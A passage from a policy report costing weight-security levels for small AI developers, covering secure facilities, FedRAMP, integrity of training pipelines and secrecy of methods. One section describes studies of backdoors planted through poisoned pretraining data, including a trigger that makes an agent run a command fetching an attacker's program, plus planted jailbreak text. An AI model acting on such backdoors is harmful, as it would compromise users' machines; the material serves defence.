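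| **Total** | **867** | **739** | **4,274** | **3,391** |

Over three years, the start-up would spend between $2.3 million and $11.1 million. Staff costs account for nearly half of the first-year gap between the low and high versions. The low version probably budgets too little for staff, since $95 an hour is unlikely to attract the specialist in state hacking that RAND wants on the team.

Neither version includes lost research time. If the new procedures take 5 percent of 20 technical employees' time, the start-up loses the equivalent of one full-time person, or about $200,000 a year at the low rate. A 20 percent loss at the high rate would cost about $1.6 million a year.

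The budget also covers far fewer than RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff. A team of 24 would cost $4.7 million a year at the low rate, bringing the start-up's total spending to about $5.1 million with every other item at its low price.

A two-person team can put most of SL3's measures in place, but it can't do as much monitoring, review or testing as a larger one, and nobody has shown how much this weakens protection. RAND says an outside team can handle breaches at SL2, but doesn't say whether contractors count towards the two dozen people at SL3. If they do, the requirement is much easier for a small company to meet.

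### How the budget compares with the CMMC figures

Without certification and assessment costs, the government figures come to about $3.4 million in the first year and $4.6 million over three years, both within the range of the worked budget. The three-year total averages about $1.5 million a year, a reasonable planning figure for SL3 with a small team.

The costs are spread quite differently over time. In later years, the government figures fall to about $594,000, less than even the low version of the start-up's budget. The Department of Defense describes Level 3's running costs as yearly fees and labour for updating technology, while the start-up's budget also covers a permanent security team, yearly testing by outsiders and dedicated machines. A one-off grant of $3 million would therefore cover most of the government's estimate, but the start-up would still need at least $739,000 every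 year afterwards.

### Where the comparison with defence contractors fails

Defence contractors mostly protect documents, so they can limit strict controls to the part of their network that handles sensitive information without disrupting the rest of the company. An AI start-up can put its weights in a similar protected area, but most of its technical staff need to work there every day. The controls would slow down its main activity, and the government figures don't include the cost of that slowdown.

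CMMC also has no equivalent of the narrow interface. A contractor's engineers have to read a drawing to use it, but AI researchers can often use a model without seeing its weights. The start-up can therefore have a protection that the contractor lacks, though someone has to build the interface.

A CMMC certificate also allows some gaps. A contractor can get conditional approval with a score of 80 percent and then has 180 days to fix the rest, although it must meet certain requirements from the start. A thief needs only one gap, though allowing some may be sensible for a scheme that covers tens of thousands of firms.

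Contractors have a better chance than start-ups of recovering what they spend on security. CSIS says that those with cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to charge allowable security costs to the government, while those with fixed-price contracts have to build the costs into future bids. A start-up can try raising its prices, but its customers pay for the model's answers, which are the same whether or not the weights are safe. Until customers ask for stronger protection, most of the money has to come from investors.

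## What does it cost to keep out a state?

State agencies have time, people and equipment that criminals lack. Eight of the 38 attack vectors that RAND listed, including getting a trained agent hired by the company, are probably out of reach for any attacker below OC4.

Closing those routes costs far more than SL3. For the 30-person start-up in the worked budget, the priced parts of SL4 would cost about $7.5 million a year, not including any special hardware. There is no price estimate for SL5 that a start-up could use. SL5 would rule out selling the model over the internet from the protected network.

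### SL4: physical limits

A start-up at SL3 can rely on software to limit what leaves the server that holds the weights. A state that knows of an unpublished flaw in that software can take it over and lift the limit. At SL4, RAND therefore does not rely on software or general-purpose computers to protect the weights. All outside connections to the weights run through specialised hardware, including a device that caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap should hold even if an intruder controls the computers on both sides of the device.

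The developer moves the weights to isolated storage that is protected against eavesdropping and the simplest ways of reading a computer's radio and electrical emissions. Guards and cameras watch the storage, and nobody may bring a phone near it.

Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by running the code in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner or operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip first produces an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. A key server checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if the code is approved.

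The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for weight security, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Gaps remained in March 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues pointed out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's ordinary processor for part of the protection, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. A start-up can't close those gaps by spending more, because the chip makers have to make the changes.

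SL4 also requires a security team that can find unknown flaws before a state uses them. AI models may make this cheaper, since they can find flaws for defenders as well as attackers. The team needs the authority to refuse to compromise on security, so a founder could no longer overrule it to meet a launch date. RAND also includes integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors, and the vetting could force a start-up to turn down money.

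The number of independent security layers rises from two to four at SL4. Suppose a state has an even chance of defeating any one layer, and defeating one doesn't help with the next. It would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four layers 6 percent, and the eight layers of SL5 0.4 percent. Keeping the layers independent is the hard part, because layers controlled by one administrator count as one. If every layer needs its own administrator and a deputy, SL4 takes eight people and SL5 takes sixteen, which is more than half of a 30-person start-up.

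### SL5: a sealed building

For SL5, RAND sketched a network with no outside connection, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, and software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. Thiergart and colleagues wrote a more concrete draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre companies and government. The draft covers only measures that a developer must start years ahead. The task force wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

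The design has two zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, meaning it has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the computers that handle the weights directly. Training, running the model and studying its internals all happen in an enclave, and researchers do the rest of their work in the outer zone. A physical limit restricts how much data can pass from an enclave to the outer zone, and anything too large has to leave on encrypted drives. Each enclave must fit in one building, so a developer may be unable to train a model across several sites.

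The building follows ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where people handle its most sensitive secrets:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes demand them. All equipment is wired, because the rules ban wireless devices.
- Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind them.
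- Someone has to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in locked containers.
- Racks in the enclaves have their own shielding, which reduces radio emissions by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. (The drafters are still unsure whether every rack needs that much.)

Access depends on five levels of private vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the building's secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Vetting starts with a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. At the top two levels, it includes interviews with the employee and their references. The company rescreens people at the highest level every 13 months. Two people must approve operations on the weights or their encryption keys.

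Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may not work without government help. They doubt that private vetting is good enough against a state and ask whether a building that a company certifies itself offers meaningful assurance. Some of the better equipment, such as encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency, is available only to the government and its contractors.

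Supplier requirements would be especially hard for a start-up to meet. The developer is supposed to agree security features with chip makers before they finalise a design, then test a sample of the finished chips. A company that rents a few dozen chips has no such influence over chip makers.

The design fits smaller developers badly because the protected network has no public-facing parts, so a start-up could not serve paying customers from it. The drafters have in mind a leading laboratory that earns more from using its models for its own AI research than from selling access to them. RAND allowed for models in production use, but it also thought that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined state.

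The design also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. That could easily be untrue for a model with seven billion weights. In such cases, the draft calls for "alternative controls" but doesn't specify them.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) says that developers can build an SL5 facility today with proven technologies. The new claim is much narrower because it covers only inference, which means running a trained model.

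The design splits the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other has only a sensor. Users need to send questions and receive answers, so the facility presumably has separate channels in and out. For the most important components and the rules by which the parts communicate, RAND uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. This is practical only for simple components, so the design leaves out every feature the facility can do without.

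Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, described what seems to be an earlier stage of the same work. They treated the data centre as a factory, listed the steps it must perform, and removed everything else. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefits. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what people may physically bring in. It is available only intermittently, and users have to tolerate delays.

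These limits make the design unsuitable for most commercial uses. A chatbot or coding assistant must answer within seconds at any hour, and start-ups change their software all the time. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also recommends that interested organisations start detailed design and prototyping, so "can build today" means the parts exist.

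An inference-only facility cannot protect a model before it arrives, so a state could still steal the weights from wherever the developer trains it. Nevo, who proposed small inference-only pilots in 2025, saw them partly as emergency shelters for models found after training to be dangerous. A start-up could use one this way for a single sensitive model, probably as one of several tenants, but its research would still take place outside the facility.

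### Which parts have a price

RAND's 2024 study, the draft SL5 standard and Nevo's proposal all lack an itemised price for SL4 or SL5, so a partial estimate has to come from the costs of individual measures.

The best official cost figures are for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. RAND wants developers at SL4 to comply with FedRAMP High, the programme's strictest baseline for unclassified services. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, collected cost estimates from eight cloud providers that sought approval between 2020 and 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million.

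These figures are not specific to the High baseline, which probably costs more than the lower ones. The providers also counted different things. One reported $367,000 for its outside assessor alone, while a small business reported $3 million for assessors, staff, contractors and system changes. The second figure is probably closer to what a start-up would pay if it started from nothing. RAND asks for compliance, not formal approval, so the start-up could at least skip finding a government agency to sponsor it, which providers told GAO was difficult.

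The price may change soon. FedRAMP is replacing its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, A to D, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot a new route to Class D, the strictest, in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027, so it is too early to know whether that route will be cheaper.

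Compliance also covers only part of what an AI developer needs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training. Standards for AI data centres are still at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft, looks for gaps in the data centres' security and makes basic recommendations.

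The table below estimates the cost of SL4 for the same 30-person start-up, using the lower prices from the SL3 budget. It includes the 24 security staff that RAND treats as the minimum at SL3. The number of flaw-finders, the number of guard posts and the guards' hourly rate are assumptions.

| Item | Cost | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 with 24 security staff | $5.09 million a year | Worked budget, low prices, later years |
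| Four specialists who look for unknown flaws | $1.59 million a year | $190.52 an hour each |
| Two guard posts, staffed at all hours | $0.70 million a year | $40 an hour for each post |
| Vetting 54 people | $0.14 million a year | $2,500 each |
| **Yearly total** | **$7.51 million** | |
| FedRAMP High compliance | $0.3 million to $3.7 million, once | GAO's range for all levels |
| Output limiter, isolated storage, confidential computing, extra layers | No price | Depends on custom designs and on chip makers |

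The priced items would cost $23 million to $26 million over three years. The true cost would be higher, because the estimate leaves out the hardware and RAND calls for a larger security team at SL4 than at SL3. Even a 24-person security team would be almost as large as the rest of the company.

For SL5, following the two-person rule by keeping two vetted people on site at all hours would cost $1.66 million a year at the earlier rate of $95 an hour per person. It would take at least nine employees. If the building is open only 50 hours a week, the cost falls to about $494,000. The secure building and its shielding would cost extra, and a start-up would need a contractor's quote for them.

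### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Nevo's estimate of "tens of billions" is for full-scale SL5 facilities that the US government would own and run with private partners. Most of that money might go to ordinary computing rather than security. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that an ordinary data centre with one gigawatt of computing costs about $8.5 billion a year, counting servers, buildings, electricity and the cost of capital. That is $42.5 billion over five years. Nevo doesn't give a size for the facilities, but if they are close to a gigawatt, ordinary chips and buildings alone would account for tens of billions.

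A smaller developer therefore can't scale the estimate down to its own size. Its total cost would depend on which expenses fall when a developer uses less computing.

| What drives the cost | At SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed | Security team, search for unknown flaws, guard posts, FedRAMP compliance, design of the output limiter | Mantraps and alarms, formal verification, two people always present |
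| Amount of computing | Chips with confidential computing, isolated machines | Shielded racks and floor space, power conditioning, inspection of parts |
| Number of staff | Vetting, integrity tests, training | Repeated interviews, escorts, personal protection for key people |

RAND's minimum security team for SL3 is 24 people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger, so the team counts as fixed for companies with up to 480 employees.

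SL4's yearly cost of $7.51 million is less than 0.1 percent of what a gigawatt data centre costs to own and run, but about 3.75 times the start-up's $2 million computing bill. Security costs that grow with computing are higher in dollars for the larger operator. If secure hardware added 10 percent to the price of computing, the gigawatt operator would pay $850 million more a year and the start-up $200,000 more.

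A leading laboratory would spend most of the money on hardware, so cheaper secure chips would help it a great deal. A start-up would spend mainly on salaries and other fixed costs, which fall only if several companies share them. IAPS adds that it is cheaper, and sometimes necessary, to build security features into a data centre from the start. A start-up that rents its computing depends on its provider having done this.

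### Lost research speed

The figures above don't include lost research time. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, treats slower research and product releases as the main burden of security, ahead of spending on staff and equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would cause the delays by requiring someone to test and sign all code before it runs inside weight enclaves. This rules out the usual way of studying a model's behaviour there, in which a researcher writes a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes the code. If approval took a day, five attempts that now fit into an afternoon would take a working week. Work outside the enclaves would suffer less, because researchers could still run unreviewed code there in confined environments.

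Repairs would also take longer. At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the system running, so engineers would not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose an urgent fault.

Security rules for staff may cost even more. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who was then co-leading the task force, said that dividing information into strict compartments, as US government programmes do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers would move to a remote data centre. These problems are harder for a start-up to work around than for a large laboratory. In a research team of five, keeping two people away from the weights could leave nobody to check the others' work.

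Nobody seems to have measured the total slowdown. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about it, and the SL4 and SL5 measures they expected to hurt productivity and collaboration were the most controversial. Brundage uses a 50 percent slowdown as an example of what no company could accept. He thinks most measures would each slow work much less than that, but would be quite disruptive if a company introduced them all at once.

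At the low hourly rate, the start-up spends about $4 million a year on its 20 technical employees, and it spends another $2 million on computing. If both became 10 percent less productive, the start-up would waste $600,000 a year. That would rise to $1.8 million at 30 percent and $3 million at 50 percent.

The damage may exceed even these sums. At half speed, a one-year project takes two years. If free models trail the leading ones by about seven months in the start-up's own field, as they did in AISI's hacking tests, a free model could overtake the start-up's product before launch.

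A developer can avoid some of the slowdown by giving researchers a well-designed interface to the weights. Brundage proposes free, well-documented designs for such interfaces, so each company doesn't have to invent its own. This would help smaller developers most, because building the interface is one of their largest one-off costs at SL3.

### Would it work?

Spending on SL5 makes sense only if the truth is somewhere between the views of RAND's most optimistic and most pessimistic experts. The most optimistic think SL3 stops every attacker, which would make SL5 unnecessary, while the most pessimistic think nothing seriously hinders a top state operation, which would make SL5 useless.

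Much of the disagreement is about particular measures. Some experts insisted that the weights cannot be safe unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. This dispute matters little to a start-up, whose whole technical staff may number only 20. Experts were just as divided over limits on output, and that dispute matters a great deal to a start-up because so much of SL4 and SL5 depends on those limits. Supporters called them an extremely useful tool that hardly affects normal work, while critics thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate users.

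There is little evidence to settle the matter. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most capable state attacks they knew of had never become public. The leading laboratories haven't provided a test case either. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A study covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither existing data centres nor the laboratories were secure enough to stop a state from stealing weights.

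The pessimists can point to famous failures. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Iran took serious steps to protect its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, but Israel and the United States sabotaged it in an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars.

Brundage accepts that security against states is very hard, and he expects developers to lose many of their ideas and techniques. He thinks weights are easier to protect because the files are large and so few people need to read them. He aims to make stealing a model much more expensive than training a new one, which is an easier goal than making theft impossible. He also expects security costs to fall as companies and governments share research.

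The Natanz case is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because those attackers had to get a small program into the facility, whereas stealing weights requires getting a large file out. The personnel-office theft is more like weight theft, since the hackers did remove a large amount of data, but the office was nothing like an SL5 facility.

Brundage's examples of success, nuclear weapons and the secret keys that secure internet traffic, are also imperfect comparisons for model weights. Nobody can copy a warhead over a network. A secret key is small enough to stay inside one specialised device, while a large model has to run on many chips at once, often for thousands of users.

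His argument also depends on size. It is much less convincing for a model that fits on a phone than for his example, which has a trillion weights. But a small model may need less protection. If a competitor could train an equivalent for $1 million, a state has little reason to spend more than that on stealing it. The exception is again a model trained on private data. A start-up with a small model of that kind would have the most trouble meeting SL5, because a state might want the weights badly and an output limit would do little to keep them in.

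## What does it cost to protect the training pipeline, and what must open-weight developers guard?

RAND points out that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding any one copy has no value. An open-weight developer therefore doesn't need output limits or sealed servers for a released model. It still has to protect unreleased weights, the data of its users and research subjects, and the integrity of the files that people download.

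Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall published weights, so safety checks have to come before release. If someone leaks the weights during those checks, the developer can no longer choose to withhold the model. An early version without safety training may need little extra protection once the finished model is public, because users can strip the safeguards from published weights at minimal cost.

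Developers that publish their weights may still have other data to keep private. A university lab may hold medical records, and a company that also runs its model for customers holds the questions they send. Models memorise some of their training text, and anyone can try to extract it from published weights, so developers have to remove private data before training.

In the worked SL3 budget for a 30-person start-up, a developer that releases its weights would still need most of the money. It could drop the narrow interface and the dedicated machines, which mainly stop weights from getting out. That would cut the low version of the budget from $867,000 to $668,000 in the first year, but only from $739,000 to $639,000 in later years. Most of the rest pays for people who watch the systems, test them and respond to breaches, and an open-weight developer still needs those people to prevent tampering.

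### Poisoned training data

An attacker can tamper with a model before training begins by planting text where the developer will collect training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Poisoning a model can take very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text, so adding clean data did not prevent the attack.

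Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried an attack more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which was poisoned. The most effective poisoned documents resembled ordinary technical writing, such as changelogs and forum answers. They contained the false claim that, in a certain situation, the right step is to run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's website. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on its user's computer.

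The backdoor survived the clean training. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily turn up in a normal request. The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test requests. An average success rate of about 8 percent per attempt could produce that figure. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, it did so on 10.5 percent of them. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one 58.3 percent.

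The main experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4 percent of requests, but that result comes from a single training run.

Getting the text into a training set is the harder part. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted on public web pages:

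- About 3.4 percent of pages have a comment section.
- Of the comments, 71.9 percent survive the conversion of the page to plain text.
- Of those, 5.5 percent are on pages that pass the developer's quality filters.

Multiplied together, these give 0.13 percent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 186,000 pages, but only about 6,300 would have a comment section to post in. A lone professional (OC2) could automate the posting. But the comments in the study averaged under 40 words, and Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough. Matching the 500,000 documents in the main backdoor experiment would take nearly 13 million comments.

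The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues found that bigger models kept less of the poison's effect after clean training, falling from about 40 percent at 65 million weights to under 15 percent at 709 million. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often as size increased, from 13.1 percent for their smallest model to 92.7 percent for their largest. This may be because Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over another, which ordinary chat training could remove, while Hu and colleagues planted the false rule about file paths, which applied only in a situation that clean training may rarely cover. Neither study shows what happens in the largest models, but a model with 4 billion weights is a realistic product for a smaller developer.

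Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider states the most likely attackers and leave financially motivated criminals off their list, reasoning that tampering with a model earns little money. The file-path backdoor weakens that argument, since a criminal who can run programs on users' computers can steal passwords or demand a ransom. Even amateurs can try to tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

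Many smaller developers never collect web text, because they fine-tune someone else's open model (train it further on their own examples). They inherit any backdoor in that model, and fine-tuning on clean data may not remove it. Their fine-tuning data is usually private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider or a break-in, which makes it an OC3 attack.

The basic defence is to record the source, date, and hash of each piece of data (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). For text written by an AI model, the record should include the model's name. These records let a developer that finds one bad document remove everything else from the same source, but they don't detect poison.

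Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 percent of the poisoned text, an attacker could still succeed by planting a thousand times as much. For a model far larger than any smaller developer would train, that larger amount would be only 0.00029 percent of the training text.

Unlike large developers, smaller ones can read all of their fine-tuning data. Reading 10,000 examples at one a minute takes 167 hours and costs about $15,800 at the $95 hourly rate used earlier. But even careful reading can miss poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter them out despite having been told exactly how the attack worked.

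Because clean data is so hard to guarantee, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by running it in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky commands. An open-weight developer can only recommend these checks to its users, since it doesn't run their copies of the model.

### Borrowed code

Almost every training program relies on free libraries written by outside developers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used library for connecting software to AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically. The attackers had compromised Trivy and probably used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

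One victim, Mercor, a $10 billion start-up that provides training data to AI companies, confirmed a major breach (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Meta then suspended its work with Mercor because the breach may have exposed AI companies' training methods (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026).

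Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible even for OC1 amateurs. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for anyone below OC3.

The cheapest defence is version pinning, which means installing an exact version that someone has checked rather than the newest one. This conflicts with the standard advice to install updates promptly, so a reasonable compromise is to wait a few days before accepting a new release, unless it fixes a flaw that attackers already exploit. Developers should also test unfamiliar code on a separate machine that holds no credentials.

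Pinning doesn't help if someone tampered with the checked version while turning its source code into a finished program. With reproducible builds, the same source code always produces identical files, so anyone can repeat the build and notice a difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for this only at the level meant to stop standard state operations (OC4). It is practical for ordinary software. More than 96 percent of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, are reproducible.

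### Training and storage

An insider or intruder who reaches the training machines can replace the weights with a poisoned version. Crude damage is easy to notice because the model's errors jump compared with earlier checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training). A replacement trained to behave normally would not cause that jump.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend digitally signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it stops matching if the file changes. The developer can keep the signed files and the training data in write-once storage, which SL2 already requires for logs.

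The cost of keeping a record of training depends on how much the developer saves. A model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing 100 checkpoints costs $28 a month. Saving the weights at every one of 100,000 training steps would cost $28,000 a month, and a full audit record would need more than the weights. Even a full record wouldn't let an outsider verify the model by repeating the training, because two runs on the same data usually produce different weights.

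Separation of duties makes tampering harder for an insider. The two-person approval that SL3 requires for code changes should also cover the training data, and whoever trains a model should not be the only person who approves its release. In a lab where only one person understands the training code, a second approver can do little to check changes to it.

### Publication

The last step is to let users check that they have the right files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any size and format. Signing and checking each take one command, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. NVIDIA marks the signed models in its catalogue with a badge.

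A signature helps only if users check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking on download is still manual. A signature also shows only that the files haven't changed since someone signed them, so a model with a backdoor from its training data can still have a valid one. If attackers steal the developer's publishing credentials, as probably happened with LiteLLM, a signature is useful only if signing requires something else, such as a hardware key that a second person holds.

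Developers often sign only part of a model release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and configuration files that come with a model. Signing the entire release and checking the signature whenever the model runs prevents the attack, but few developers on open model hubs do so.

Many users also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on their own computers, they download a compressed copy, often made by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None included enough information about how the files were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly and compare.

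The problem looks cheap to fix. For four collections that disclosed most of their inputs, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and rebuilt seven of eight compressed files exactly. They also found a software setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and reduced quality by 0.06 percent. An open-weight developer can go further by publishing and signing its own compressed copies, so users don't have to trust a stranger's.

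### What the defences cost

The table estimates the cost of these measures for a 30-person developer with 20 technical employees. These costs are in addition to those of general security controls, though a developer that already pays for SL3 will have some of the measures, such as second approvals. The hourly rates are the same as those used earlier. The hours, the amount of storage and the price of vetting are assumptions.

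| Aimed at | Measure | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 and OC2 | Signing software | Free | Free |
| | Setting up signing, pinned libraries and data records (240 hours) | $22,800 | $0 |
| | Keeping them up to date (6 hours a week) | $29,600 | $29,600 |
| OC3 | Second approvals (1 hour a week per technical employee) | $98,800 | $98,800 |
| | Write-once storage for 50 terabytes | $12,000 | $12,000 |
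| | Reading 10,000 fine-tuning examples | $15,800 | $15,800 |
| | Two outside testers for two weeks | $41,600 | $41,600 |
| OC4 | One specialist who rebuilds and checks every release | $396,300 | $396,300 |
| | Commercial vetting of 20 people | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| | Vetting and hardware checks good enough to stop a state | No price | No price |
| **Total with a price** | | **$666,900** | **$644,100** |

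Protection against amateurs and opportunists costs about $52,000 in the first year, nearly all of it staff time. Adding the OC3 measures brings the total to about $221,000, and second approvals are the largest part of the increase.

An open-weight developer could combine the OC3 pipeline measures with SL2 for everything else. That would cost about $521,000 in the first year and $427,000 in later years. An insider could still leak a model before its release, but that may be an acceptable risk if the model will be public in a few months anyway.

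The OC4 total is much less reliable, because a $2,500 check may well miss an agent whom a state has trained for the job. To protect research methods at this level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague takes over and may notice something wrong. Many small labs have no one who could take over. Nobody seems to have published a price for private vetting that would reliably catch a state's agent.

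### Why methods are harder to keep secret than weights

The measures above protect files from tampering, but some developers also want to keep their training methods secret. A developer can't lock a method on a server the way it can lock weights, because the people who improve and run the method have to know it. Outsiders can also work out some methods by watching how a model behaves.

The experts in RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic insights worried most about people. Employees reveal information in casual conversation and conference talks, and they take what they know to their next job. Of the 44 attack vectors in the study, six are specific to methods, including former employees and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

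The study defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each of the same five classes of attacker. Each level builds on the one below it and on the corresponding security level for weights. The table gives examples of what each level adds and what it would mean for a lab that publishes its research.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on a lab that publishes |
|---|---|---|
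| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection on important computers | Almost none |
| ISL2 | Sensitive work shared only within the team that needs it, encrypted messages, formal exit procedures | Small, and useful for unpublished results |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, no personal devices, clean desks | Awkward where everyone works on everything |
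| ISL4 | Isolated networks, review of publications and social media posts, no cloud-based coding assistants | Conflicts with normal academic life |
| ISL5 | Staff vetted to the standard of a security clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site | Incompatible with a university |

RAND describes the costs without giving figures. Most ISL2 measures are cheap for what they provide. At ISL3, the ban on personal devices would cost a 30-person developer about $45,000 if it bought everyone a $1,500 work laptop. From ISL3 on, the main drawback is lost collaboration.

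A lab that publishes its methods avoids most of this. It needs to keep secret only its unfinished work, for which ISL2 is probably enough, and anything it decides never to publish. The secrets don't last long anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a method that halves the computing needed for training gives its owner a lead of about eight months.

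A lab can protect its weights and its training methods at different levels. It could publish how it trained a model but keep the weights secret, perhaps because the model is dangerous. This works only against people who can't afford to repeat the training, so it offers little protection for a small model that costs $50,000 to train.

Openness can both help and harm integrity. If a lab publishes its data records and code, outsiders can look for tampering at no cost to the lab, but attackers can study the same material. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who has a copy can rewrite poisoned text until it passes. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers will test their text on publicly released filters. A lab that values openness could publish everything except the exact settings of its current filter, and release those settings after it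 switches to a new filter.

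## How do these costs compare with smaller developers' budgets?

A 30-person start-up with a budget of about $8 million a year would have to spend between 10 and 46 percent of it to reach SL3. The parts of SL4 that have been priced would take nearly all of it. A company with a budget of $1 billion a year could pay for SL3 with a few percent of it, because much of the cost hardly depends on a developer's size. Small developers also have more trouble finding people to do the work.

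### From a university lab to Mistral

The richest smaller developers have a lot of money. Mistral, the French start-up whose model leaked in 2024, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The company called this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

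Spread evenly over three years, Mistral's funding round comes to €1 billion a year, which is a reasonable figure to compare with the security costs. The company's actual yearly budget may differ, because it also has revenue. It plans to spend the new money on research, computing and expansion abroad.

Even Mistral has far less money than the leading laboratories. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market filing. That is roughly forty times Mistral's funding round.

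Most smaller developers have a tiny fraction of Mistral's money. The comparison below uses five hypothetical budgets for them, based on assumed staff numbers and computing costs. Each employee costs $197,600 a year, the low rate from the SL3 budget, so a developer with 30 employees and $2 million of computing has a budget of $7.9 million, excluding rent and other overheads. The university lab's budget is a flat $1.5 million, since doctoral students cost much less than engineers. Developers can substitute their own numbers.

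### What companies normally spend on security

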